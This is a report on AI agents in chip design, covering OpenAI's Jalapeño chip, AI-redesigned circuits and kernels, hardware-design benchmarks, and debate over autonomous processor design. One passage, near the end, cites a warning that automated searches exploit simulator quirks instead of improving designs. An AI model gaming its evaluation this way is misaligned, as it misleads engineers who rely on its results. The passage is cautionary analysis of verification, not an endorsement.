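Jalapeño runs trained models (inference) but does not train new ones. OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) credits Broadcom with silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica with the boards and racks. TSMC manufactures the chip on a 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

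OpenAI says the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers the OpenAI engineers' presentation at an annual processor conference, reports that the nine months began with the first RTL and that the architecture concept dates from late 2024. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis count from the first hiring in mid-2024, about 16 months before tape-out in November 2025.

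OpenAI expects to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production at the end of 2027. On that schedule, volume production comes almost three and a half years after the first hires. If the work from RTL to tape-out would have taken 14 months without AI, the models shortened a project of nearly four years by five months.

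Nobody has published an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. Shan and colleagues see the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. The team also did not have to support software from older chips.

People made the main architectural decisions. For example, OpenAI's architects considered using separate chips for reading a prompt and for generating the answer, but rejected the idea. This split was Sankaralingam's example of an idea the industry missed. The balance between the two kinds of work shifts during the day, so one kind of chip would often stand idle while requests queued for the other. The system would also have to send the KV cache between chips. Jalapeño does both jobs and switches off the parts it isn't using.

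### Smaller multipliers

The June announcement said only that OpenAI's models sped up "parts" of the design. Two months later, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) named those parts. The models helped engineers explore different implementations, shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and optimised the arithmetic circuits. The engineers used XLS, a hardware language whose compiler turns a designer's description of a calculation into Verilog. The short cycles let them make major changes as late as the day they froze the RTL.

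In November, OpenAI published a more detailed account of the circuits. According to 凤凰网's summary, the team began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025. In the vector unit, which applies the same operation to many numbers at once, the model changed the adders, multipliers, conversions between number formats and how the work was divided into clock cycles. In the matrix unit, it redesigned the circuits that multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products.

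One new multiplier took up about 15% less standard-cell area after synthesis and delivered its result after one clock cycle instead of two. Logic fast enough to finish in one cycle saves area because the designer can remove the storage elements that hold the intermediate result between cycles. A new adder was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles.

At Hot Chips, OpenAI reported a 56% gain over the human baseline for multiplying numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. ServeTheHome does not define the measure. If it is the reduction in area times delay for the multiplier above, it is close to the 57.5% reduction calculated from the earlier figures (0.85 × 1/2 = 0.425).

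The savings are smaller over whole units. OpenAI estimates that the changes cut the cell area of the vector unit by about 13% and the matrix unit by about 10%. Shan and colleagues also give 10% for the matrix unit, but 8% for the vector unit. Their vector unit figure may be lower because it includes the unit's memories, which are not standard cells and would not have been shrunk by the new circuits.

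Short number formats suit this kind of work because a multiplier that uses them can be tested on every possible input. Two BF16 inputs have 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations, which a simulator running a billion tests per second can check in about four seconds. The same simulator would need centuries to check two 32-bit inputs. Jalapeño's matrix unit can also multiply 4-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible pairs. Even a very unusual multiplier proposed by a model therefore carries little risk of an undetected error.

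OpenAI says that tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the new circuits work at full speed, but they cannot confirm the 10% and 13% area savings, because nobody manufactured a version of the chip with the human designs. Those figures are still based on synthesis results.

If a matrix unit is 10% smaller, about 11% more units fit in the same space (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). The extra units help the chip read long prompts faster but do much less for generating text, whose speed depends mostly on memory.

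The redesigned circuits can therefore explain only a small part of Jalapeño's overall lead. On three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, based on each chip's rated power. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. They consider the comparison somewhat unfair because Jalapeño uses a newer generation of memory and its main competitor will be Nvidia's Rubin. Jalapeño still produced more text per megawatt than Rubin did in its first published results, at about the same cost per token.

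### AMD's processors

AMD's circuits were probably harder to improve, because its engineers had already optimised them heavily. OpenAI's models rewrote the SystemVerilog of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU and its next flagship CPU.

| Design | Reported gain | Has it reached silicon? |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, vector unit | About 13% less cell area | Yes |
| Jalapeño, matrix unit | About 10% less cell area | Yes |
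| AMD's flagship GPU, important blocks | Up to 14% better PPA | AMD has sent some changes for manufacture and saved others for later versions |
| AMD's next flagship CPU, important blocks | Less than 10% better PPA | AMD has validated the changes |

The title of Ferreira's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (2026) applies the 14% figure to the whole GPU design, but it is the best result for individual blocks. It is also unclear how OpenAI combines power, performance and area into one percentage. If it multiplies power, delay and area together, a 14% improvement could mean that each fell by about 5%, since 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

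OpenAI says this progress took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year, a speedup of at least 2.4 times. This is close to the 2.8 times estimated above for a whole design team with agents, but OpenAI's figure covers only the improvement of finished blocks.

AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is stronger evidence than any of the endorsements that Synopsys and Cadence quote, because AMD bears the cost if a rewritten block fails in its flagship product. But AMD is not neutral, since OpenAI has agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. AMD also says the two companies' joint work has shaped its MI400 generation and now extends to the MI500. OpenAI has its own reason to help, because a 1% cut in power saves 60 megawatts in a 6-gigawatt fleet.

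### Code for the chip that AI writes

OpenAI's models have also written much of Jalapeño's software, which is separate from the chip's RTL and layout. The code consists of kernels for the steps of a language model, such as attention. OpenAI writes them in its own language, Gluon, which lets the programmer control where each number is stored on the chip. Shan and colleagues compare the style to assembly, the lowest-level code that people normally write, and say that some kernels are about 3,000 lines long.

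Engineers worked closely with the AI on the early kernels, then gave more of the work to a scaled-up internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For example, to run DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño needed kernels for that model's unusual form of attention. OpenAI had never written such kernels, and Codex produced them without help from the company's kernel engineers. With Codex, the team got three models that were not in the original plan running at high performance within two months.

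The agent usually starts from a kernel that gives correct answers and looks for faster versions. OpenAI tests these with correctness checks and a sanitizer, a program that catches mistakes while the code runs. A simulator predicts speed to within 5% of the real chip, so many versions can fail before one takes up time on the hardware. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the AI's kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. (A mixture-of-experts block sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.) If those blocks took up half of the running time, the whole model would run at most

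1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 1.8) = 1.29

times as fast.

OpenAI's engineers can understand the kernels by reading the code line by line, which Chenna and Hashemi cannot do with the metal shapes in their radio chips. But someone who did not write the 3,000 lines of near-assembly would need a long time to work out why each number moves when it does, and Codex can replace the code before they finish. In practice, engineers therefore rely on tests. Shan and colleagues checked the finished system with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the models scored about as well as on Nvidia's chips. This test would expose a badly broken kernel but could miss a small error that appears only in very long texts.

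An error in a kernel is much easier to fix than one in a circuit. OpenAI can load a corrected kernel the same day, whereas a faulty multiplier would be in every chip the factory had already made.

Using AI to program chips has also influenced their design. OpenAI describes Jalapeño as a clear and predictable target for people and AI to program. Shan and colleagues partly disagree. Most AI accelerators let software decide when data moves into the memory beside each core. Jalapeño's cores instead use a cache and depend on fetching data before it is needed, which can be faster but is harder to reason about. The architects could accept this difficulty because they expected Codex to do the tedious search for good kernels. A company that relied on human programmers might have chosen a slower chip that was easier to program.

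### AlphaEvolve and the unnecessary bits

Google's first published example of a language model changing a TPU circuit is much smaller. It comes from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind presented in a May 2025 white paper.

AlphaEvolve runs the same loop of rewriting and scoring as the later *Agentic Architect*. An engineer marks the parts of the program that may change. The system then gives Google's Gemini models the current code and some earlier versions with their scores, and the models propose edits. It stores each scored version in a database. For the next round, it picks mostly high-scoring versions, but also some chosen for being different, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

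For the TPU, engineers gave it a highly optimised arithmetic circuit from the matrix unit and asked for less area and power with the same function. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite of the Verilog that removed unnecessary bits. Google has not published the code, but a small example shows how a bit can be unnecessary. The largest product of two 8-bit numbers is 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits into 16 bits. If the Verilog reserves 20 bits for it, as in

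`wire [19:0] product = a * b;`

the top four are always zero. Changing 19 to 15 removes four wires and lets the designer narrow every adder that receives the product.

An equivalence checker can prove that such a change never affects the answer. Google required the new circuit to pass what it calls robust verification, and the TPU's designers confirmed it was correct before including it in a forthcoming chip.

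According to the white paper, the synthesis tools also found the same improvement on their own. These tools remove logic that always outputs zero, so the finished TPU might have been the same size without AlphaEvolve. The edit mainly cleaned up the source code at an earlier stage. It shows that a language model could safely change production RTL in 2025, but Jalapeño's one-cycle multiplier is far stronger evidence of better hardware.

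AlphaEvolve's work on TPU software had a larger effect. It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made an important kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In December 2025, Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers.

### Parts of a large chip and the whole of a small one

Jalapeño's main die is about as large as a chipmaking machine can expose at once, roughly 800 square millimetres. About a thousand of Frostbite's four-tile blocks would fit on it. OpenAI's models redesigned circuits that are repeated many times across the die, and Broadcom and OpenAI's engineers were responsible for the rest. Verkor's and Hsu's agents did every step, but on designs that one or two engineers could have handled.

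A small improvement to a leading chip can be worth far more money than a complete small processor. Human designers are also harder to beat on such a chip, because AMD's engineers had already spent years on their circuits, while nobody had tried to make the best possible version of VerCore. But the work requires less independence from the AI, because OpenAI's models received a block with a known function, existing tests and engineers who could judge the result. The models did not have to decide what the chip should do or notice that two blocks had been designed on different assumptions about each other.

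OpenAI is now testing its models on complete designs too. The November account also describes work with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to improve existing RISC-V cores and design one from a specification.

The multiplier that finishes in one cycle also requires changes to the circuits around it, which were designed to read its result after two cycles. If nobody changes them, they either read the wrong number or waste a cycle waiting, even though the multiplier itself is correct. Someone has to find and adjust every circuit that depends on the old timing, then rerun the tests for the entire unit. A change that affects several blocks, such as a different way of sharing the memory, would require far more of these adjustments.

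## Whether agents can design a leading processor alone

No agent has yet designed a leading processor alone. OpenAI's models have improved parts of very large chips, and Verkor's and Hsu's agents have designed whole small ones, but no agent has designed a whole very large chip. Tests published in 2026 help explain why. Agents now solve nearly all short hardware coding problems, and they are good at improving a design when they can measure every attempt. They do much worse when they must judge a design without a simulator, and many of their designs that pass one set of tests fail the next. Engineers disagree about how long people will remain necessary, partly because they mean different things by "alone".

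### Short design problems

The best-known test of hardware coding is Nvidia's CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems). Engineers wrote its tasks, which include writing a circuit from a specification, changing an existing one and finding bugs. A hidden testbench then decides whether the answer is right. These are the latest results on the 78 tasks that start from a specification:

| Model | How it worked | Tasks solved |
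|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | Agent that revises its code over many rounds | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | ChipArc, a group of agents with a shared memory | 77 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Kolpona, an agent built on a small open model | 46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Model alone, without tools | 29 |

The GPT-5.3 agent described in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) also solved every task in four other categories, where 0% to 26% of its designs had passed after the first round. *Kolpona* (2026) shows how much a harness can improve a small model's results and how far it still trails the best models.

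Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) also ran Kimi K3 on harder tasks in *ChipArc*. In one set of 75, the agents had to work inside existing projects, with a median of 52 files and about 17,000 lines of code, without being told which files to change. They solved 73, for $1.74 each. In ChipArc, the language model only proposes changes, and an ordinary program runs the tests and keeps a change only if the results improve.

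CVDP therefore no longer separates the best systems, and it is more useful to ask how many of the passing designs are correct. *ChipArc* checked 448 of its own passing designs by comparing them with reference designs, where these existed (216 cases), and by rerunning the testbenches with different random inputs. It found that 31 (7%) were wrong, and there may be others among the designs without a reference.

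The team found another fault in a small encryption circuit by using a formal tool to check every legal sequence of inputs up to a fixed length. After finishing a job, the circuit waited for its start signal to fall before accepting another. If a new start pulse arrived during that wait, the circuit ignored it. The official tests always left several clock cycles between jobs, so they never triggered the fault.

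Each of these groups tested its own system. In July, the industry body Si2 opened a public leaderboard for CVDP that marks which results someone else has verified, as Berke (2026) explains in *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard*.

### Errors that surface several words later

A chip that runs a language model is harder to test than most CVDP circuits because it reads and updates stored values, such as the KV cache, for each new token. If the cache saves a result before the next part of the chip is ready to take it, and that part stays busy for a few cycles, the cache may save the same result twice. The current token is still correct, and the error appears only when the chip reads the extra entry for a later token. In one small example, the stored values were wrong from the second step, but the chip didn't produce a wrong token until the sixth.

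*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested four of the strongest recent models on such circuits. The agents had to write RTL that ran versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama on an FPGA and matched a reference program exactly, including every stored number. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the final hidden tests with 61% of its designs, Claude Opus 5.5 with 56%, GPT-6 Astra with 50% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 48%.

The starting point mattered more than the choice of model. On four of the models, agents tried both starting points. They succeeded in 58% of attempts when they had a working accelerator to adapt, and in 34% when they had only the interfaces and some arithmetic parts.

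The team then retested 69 of the accepted designs on 32 new sequences each. The designs got 96% of the sequences exactly right, but 45 of the 69 got at least one wrong within the 32 steps that the original tests had covered. Over 256 steps, only 20 designs handled all eight ordinary new inputs correctly. This is a reason for caution about Verkor's VerTQ, whose only test through a complete language model covered 64 tokens.

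Agents succeeded about twice as often when tests gave them more detailed feedback. They succeeded in 144 of 384 attempts when the tests reported only wrong outputs, and in 295 when the tests also identified the first stored number that was wrong. About half of the attempts that still failed had run out of time, tool calls or tokens. Agents might therefore do much better with the same models if engineers gave them more informative tests, but for those tests someone has to build a reference program that lists every stored value.

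The same agents also tried to make already correct designs run at least 5% faster with almost no extra area. They succeeded in 569 of 1,536 attempts, but in 571 they ended without a correct design. OpenAI's work on AMD's circuits also involved improving correct designs, so these failures show why AMD validated the changes itself.

### From code to layout

*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the later part of the process. The agents had to take PicoRV32, a small open-source RISC-V core, through synthesis and layout with commercial tools at two target speeds. They then had to make an engineering change order, a late correction to a nearly finished layout. The team compared three kinds of agent and four language models on design quality, the number of stages completed, and quality relative to the time and money spent.

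Written instructions about chip design helped the agents understand individual steps, but did not ensure that they finished the whole sequence. Many layout failures came from commands in Tcl, the scripting language that commercial tools use, because a command that works in one version or mode of a tool may fail in another. Agents that got equally far differed in cost-efficiency by a factor of up to 141.

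Hsu's agent had no such trouble with a similar core, but it used OpenROAD, whose scripts and examples are public. Language models have probably seen much less about commercial tools, whose manuals are often available only to customers. If that is the reason, vendors can largely solve the problem by training models on their own tools, as Synopsys and OpenAI plan to do. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), which tested 11 models on 353 layout tasks, also found a large gap between how well the models understood the concepts and how well they operated the tools.

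### Agents as architects

All these tests begin after someone has decided what to build. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 problems from that earlier stage, such as designing a cache policy or choosing the dimensions of an accelerator. It used a simulator to compare each design with an established one.

Agents attempted every problem at three levels of help. At the first, they could simulate one design after another and learn from the results. At the second, they received the simulator's source code and had to set up their own experiments, and their first valid submission was final. At the third, they received only a description of the workload and the limits on the design, with no simulator. In the table, a score of 1.00 means an agent's designs did as well on average as the established ones.

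| Agent | Repeated simulation | Simulator's source code | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 | 1.32 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

In one problem, repeated simulation helped GPT-5.5 reject a slow method and then improve on the standard one. Eight AI chips connected in a ring each hold some numbers, and all of them need the totals. The standard method took 15,775 clock cycles. GPT-5.5 tried a method with fewer steps, but it took 64,772 cycles in simulation because the messages had to travel too far around the ring. The agent then went back to the standard method and divided the data into smaller pieces so that transfers could overlap, which reduced the time to 10,188 cycles.

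With the source code, GPT-5.5 wrote a script that tried many versions of an accelerator and found one that scored 18.75. With the prepared simulator, it had only matched the established design on that problem, scoring 1.00. Its average was higher at the second level mostly because of this one result. If it had scored 1.00 again, the average would have been about 1.6.

Without a simulator, agents had to predict how well their designs would work, and they were usually far too optimistic. GPT-5.5 expected one memory controller to deliver 41.8 gigabytes per second and the established design to deliver 38.6. The established design was actually faster, at 72.5 gigabytes per second to the new controller's 62.9. Across all its predictions, the true result fell within GPT-5.5's predicted range only 15% of the time.

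The agents also invented very little. Of the 72 designs the agents wrote code for, a language model acting as judge found only one that did more than combine and tune known ideas, a cache policy that was 9% slower than the textbook one. The results were more favourable in Sankaralingam's experiment, where language models proposed workable mechanisms in 95% of runs, but those models received a precise statement of a problem that researchers already knew had a good solution.

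*ArchEval* concludes that agents are "useful optimization assistants rather than autonomous architects", but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Each agent attempted each problem only once at each level, three of the four models were small or cheap, and even GPT-5.5 is older than the models in *AIChipBench*. Nobody tested human architects on the third level. They might also predict badly without a simulator, which is one reason chip companies build simulators so early in a project.

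### Describing the circuit in C++

Agents may also do better if they don't start by writing RTL. In high-level synthesis, a designer describes a calculation in C++, and a compiler decides what happens in each clock cycle and writes the Verilog. A UCLA study, *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2026), compared this approach with writing RTL directly on 11 tasks from AI, robotics and search. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five rounds of an hour each, and the designs had to fit on an FPGA.

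Designs that began in C++ ran 2.31 times as fast on average as those that agents wrote directly in RTL, across 15 pairs of task and model. When agents then edited the Verilog that the compiler had produced, the average was 2.62 times, but this covers only 13 of those pairs. On the same 13, C++ alone averaged about 2.16 times, so the editing added roughly 21% to the speed.

The largest gain came on a task from robot vision. A program that detects objects often draws several overlapping boxes around the same object, and the circuit has to keep the best box and discard the rest. In C++, the agent needed two short instructions to make the circuit examine 256 boxes at once, and the compiler turned them into 43,914 lines of Verilog. When the same agent wrote the RTL itself, it produced 378 lines, for a circuit that examined 32 boxes at a time in one phase and 8 in the other. The C++ version took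 127,000 clock cycles, compared with 1.86 million for the RTL version.

It also used 118,000 lookup tables, compared with 5,454 for the RTL version. The study scored designs on speed and required only that they use no more than 60% of the FPGA. In a chip sold by the million, the extra area would cost money, so the faster circuit might not be the better choice.

Editing the Verilog allowed small improvements that the compiler had missed. The circuit discards a box if it overlaps a better one by more than half of the area that the two cover together. If the boxes have areas *a* and *b* and overlap by *i*, they cover *a* + *b* − *i* together, and the compiler had built the test as

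*a* + *b* − *i* < 2*i*

GPT-5.6 Sol moved the *i* to the other side:

*a* + *b* < 3*i*

The two conditions are equivalent, but the second needs no subtraction. Using it shortened the circuit's slowest path from 3.60 to 3.31 nanoseconds, which met the target of 3.33.

On two small tasks, however, GPT-5.6 Sol's direct RTL was nearly twice as fast as its C++ version. The team ran each experiment only once. Without the largest gain, 13.8 times, the average gain from using C++ would fall from 2.62 times to about 2.3. But the average leaves out three tasks on which Gemini succeeded in C++ and produced no valid RTL directly.

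On six tasks, the weaker model's designs were 40% as fast as the stronger model's when both wrote RTL, and 95% as fast when both used C++. The compiler supplied knowledge that the weaker model lacked. People built that knowledge into the compiler, so an agent that uses it depends more on earlier human work, even though it needs less help from human colleagues.

### What the tests leave out

A benchmark needs a definite right answer, so its tasks have clear requirements. *AIChipBench* even specifies how to round every number. The requirements for real chips are often vague or contradictory. A customer may ask for a chip that will be "fast enough" for AI models nobody has built yet, and the architects have to find out what that means before they can write a specification.

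Leading processors also contain millions of lines of code, far more than even the CVDP projects with 17,000 lines. Much of this code comes from earlier generations. Some of it exists only to avoid a fault in another block, and the engineer who knew why may have left the company. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents 511 tasks that require agents to navigate existing hardware projects, which is closer to the work of designing a leading processor.

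Every test described above concerns digital logic. A leading chip also needs analogue circuits, for example to generate its clock and to send signals to memory. As with radio circuits, no equivalence checker can prove that these work. The chip's package also has to carry away heat and connect several pieces of silicon without bending or cracking. On an FPGA, the manufacturer has already solved these problems. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) compares earlier tests of agents and finds that none included the last repairs before manufacture, which fix violations of factory rules in a finished layout.

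Manufacture also demands far more certainty than a benchmark does. Suppose a chip has 200 different blocks and each is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are correct is

*p*^200

If each block has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole chip is correct is only 13%. Raising that to 90% would require 99.95% per block. If 7% of blocks were wrong, as among *ChipArc*'s passing designs, the chip would almost certainly have a fault. Chip companies test blocks much more thoroughly than a benchmark does, and software can work around some faults, so these numbers do not predict the outcome of a real project. But they show that an agent can score 95% on a benchmark and still be far from reliable enough to design a whole processor alone.

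More tests help only if they detect errors. In *DVBench* (2026), which measures how well agents verify designs, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one testbench that reached 100% on all four measures of code coverage but caught only 80% of the faults planted in the circuit.

### Why most experts keep people involved

Bill Dally of Nvidia said in 2026 that AI is still "a long way" from designing chips without human input, and he gives verification as the main obstacle (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*). Nvidia's agents already explore possible architectures, and the company hopes AI will also speed up verification, but for now it still has to emulate its designs and run experiments on them. *AIChipBench*, published in November, supports Dally's point about verification. The agents it tested could write thousands of lines of plausible RTL but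 often could not tell that it was wrong. In the long term, Dally expects groups of specialised agents to divide the work much as human teams do today.

Verkor considers experience more important. After VerCore, it argued that experienced architects would have to guide its system. With VerTQ, the agent designed the architecture itself, but human review became the main bottleneck. This still supports the claim that experienced people are necessary, though mostly before and after the run.

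Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard, who also worked on *ArchEval*, wants the architect to set the goals and decide whether to accept the result. Reddi calls this approach "Architecture 2.0". *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of the online book about it, warns that an automated search often exploits quirks of the simulator instead of improving the design. It therefore recommends evaluating the AI and the people who make decisions with it as one system. The 148 designs in *AIChipBench* that passed every test the agents could see but failed the final check are consistent with this warning, although most were probably ordinary mistakes.

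*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, March 2026) takes a similar position. Its 30 authors include researchers from Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, AMD and Synopsys, as well as Azalia Mirhoseini, who co-led AlphaChip. The paper calls for AI to take part in every stage of design, because new AI models appear within months while new hardware takes years, but it also says that collaboration between people and agents must remain a central concern. Jalapeño, which OpenAI announced three months later, fits this description well.

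### The case for full autonomy

Architect Labs is more optimistic and expects that most companies will not need a design team. Its best evidence is Redwood and Frostbite, but no factory has made either chip, and both relied on the company's own experienced engineers. A company without a design team might also still rely on its supplier's architects. Many companies already buy chip design as a service, and agents could make it cheap enough for many more without removing people from the process.

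In *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026), Linyang Li of the start-up Nova Silicon argues that only a fully autonomous system would change the industry. Li expects such systems to be "tens to hundreds of times faster" than those that wait for people. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain does require people to do less than 1% of what they did before. But a company can benefit from a much smaller gain. The estimate that a team of 100 could do the work of 280 designers left people in charge of architecture and review.

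Li also gives a reason to expect language models to succeed where earlier machine learning did not. Difficult problems in chip design often come from a rare combination of ordinary conditions. Ten conditions with ten possible values each give 10^10 combinations, and past designs contain only a few of them. A program that learns only from past designs has no basis for handling a new combination. Li argues that a language model can instead reason from the physics of the circuit.

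Li presents no experiments, and *AIChipBench* gives the argument only limited support. Agents did solve many problems that no earlier program could have attempted. But of the 85 sequences that accepted designs got wrong within 32 steps, 57 involved a slow memory or a reset during work, and only nine involved new input alone. Slow memory and resets are ordinary conditions, and the agents had not reasoned well enough about what happens when they coincide with other events.

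### Four meanings of "alone"

Some of this disagreement disappears once it is clear what people would stop doing.

| What nobody does any more | Closest case so far | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Step in between specification and layout | VerCore and Hsu's cores | Wrote the specification and chose the tools |
| Choose the architecture | Frostbite | Chose the test programs and set limits |
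| Read the design before manufacture | Hickey's chip | Directed the agents and read what they had to prove |
| Decide what the chip is for | None | Everything before the specification |

Agents have achieved the first kind of autonomy on small processors. Architect Labs and Li mostly mean the first and second kinds. Reddi is mainly concerned with who sets the goal and accepts the result, so an agent could do everything in the first two rows without contradicting Reddi.

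In December 2025, Zang and colleagues wrote that no language-model agent had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without people. That is still true a year later. Hickey's chip has gone to a factory, but it is tiny and was designed with a lot of human direction. Jalapeño is industrial-grade, but people designed most of it.

### What counts as a leading processor

The word "leading" is just as ambiguous. Frostbite may be the most efficient design of its size for certain programs, and its way of running them is new. If a leading processor only has to beat existing ones at something, agents may be close to designing one, and manufacturing Frostbite could show whether they already have.

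Customers would use a stricter standard and call an AI chip leading only if they would buy it instead of Nvidia's Rubin. Such a chip needs the newest memory, an advanced manufacturing process, fast links to thousands of other chips, and software that runs well from the first day. Agents have contributed to the arithmetic circuits and kernels of one such chip, Jalapeño, but no agent has been responsible for a whole chip of this kind.

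The RTL of leading processors is secret, so their makers are also much better placed than outsiders to train such an agent. Nvidia has trained language models on the RTL and design documents of every GPU it has designed, though according to Tom's Hardware it uses them mainly to answer junior engineers' questions. If an agent does design a leading processor alone, it may well do so at a company that already makes them.

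### Whether judgement can come from tool feedback

Experienced architects have good judgement largely because they have seen many designs succeed and fail. Agents can gain this kind of experience much faster by simulating thousands of designs. In *ArchEval*, the weak results came when agents could not run simulations, and in *AIChipBench*, more precise feedback doubled the number of successes. Andrew Kahng, a critic of AlphaChip, and two UCSD colleagues reach a related conclusion in *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026). They think the remaining work is mainly to build better systems around the models, with better evaluation, memory, coordination and verification.

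A new architecture has no simulator at first, a situation that *ArchEval* imitated at its third level. But agents don't have to rely on intuition alone. Architect Labs's agents tested their ideas for Frostbite on a fast model of the whole chip, and GPT-5.5 did well in *ArchEval* when it could build its own experiments. With a good simulator, an agent with poor intuition may choose better than an architect who has good intuition but no time to simulate.

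However, simulation can only compare designs on the programs that someone chooses to run, and a processor started today will run software written years from now. When OpenAI's architects rejected separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers, they relied on knowing how demand changes during the day. An agent could use such data too, but it would still have to guess how people will use AI when the chip goes on sale. Architects learn whether they guessed right only once every few years, and agents can't get that feedback any faster.

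### Who answers for a failed chip

In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, because a table inside the chip lacked a few entries. The chip had passed Intel's tests, and replacing the faulty chips cost the company $475 million. A similar mistake today could affect every machine in a data centre.

Someone has to decide that a design is ready and bear the consequences if it is not. An agent cannot pay for a second manufacturing run or compensate a customer. Its developer could accept liability in a contract, but a chip company would still have to judge whether it could rely on that promise. Even if agents became better than engineers at every technical task, a company would probably still want a named person to approve the tape-out.

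That requirement alone would hardly slow a project down, since approval can take minutes. Gathering enough evidence to approve the design responsibly takes longer. *ChipArc* helps by recording why it accepted each change. Its developers replayed 866 of these decisions from the stored records without running the language model again. After a failure, engineers could use such a record to find the change that caused it and the test that failed to catch the problem. They would still have to work out which tests were missing before manufacture.

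## What faster design would do to the pace of AI hardware

After a company approves a tape-out, a year or more usually passes before the new AI chip reaches data centres in large numbers. Chip-design agents can do little to shorten most of that time. If design takes two years and everything after it takes one, even instant design would make the project only three times faster. Companies would still gain from faster design, because their chips would be more up to date, somewhat better and more specialised. The number of chips they can get depends mainly on factories, memory, packaging and power.

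### From architecture to data centre

Krishna and colleagues write that a leading-edge chip takes a team of several hundred engineers 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. Their paper uses the 18 to 36 months both for the time to market and for the time to tape-out, which differ by about a year. The figures below use the time to tape-out, because Verkor's forecast does. TechRadar, citing Reuters, reports in *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* that designing OpenAI's first chip may cost more than $500 million.

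The factory then makes a set of masks, the patterned plates used to project each layer of the chip onto silicon. A set for a 2 nm process costs more than $30 million, according to Krishna and colleagues. The first chips arrive roughly six months after tape-out, unless the customer pays much more to speed this up, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year* reports. Engineers test these chips with real software and at different temperatures and voltages.

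If the chips work, volume production can begin. In its forecasts of Huawei's output, the research group Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip. Installation takes time too. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes four months between the sale of a Huawei chip and its first use.

| Stage | Months | Months since the start |
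|---|---|---|
| Architecture to tape-out | 18 to 36 | 18 to 36 |
| Masks and first chips | 6 | 24 to 42 |
| Tests of the first chips | 3 (an assumption) | 27 to 45 |
| First production run | 5 | 32 to 50 |
| Delivery and installation | 4 | 36 to 54 |

In this table, 18 months pass between tape-out and a working data centre. A company can shorten this period by ordering memory early, or by starting production before the tests are complete and risking having to scrap the wafers. The period can also be longer, as with Jalapeño, where the bulk of production is expected about two years after tape-out.

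### Most chips need another attempt

The calendar above assumes that the first version works, which is now rare. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips achieved first-silicon success (a first manufactured version good enough for production), down from 14.4% in 2024. Most respondents went through several versions.

The survey had 604 participants, 320 of them on such projects, according to a companion report, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Five per cent of 320 is 16 people, but chance alone would not explain a drop from 14.4%. The longer trend is less certain. In the 2022 study, 24% of projects succeeded the first time, according to SemiWiki's coverage. The survey's recruitment method has since changed, so Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises caution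 in comparing exact figures from before and after 2024.

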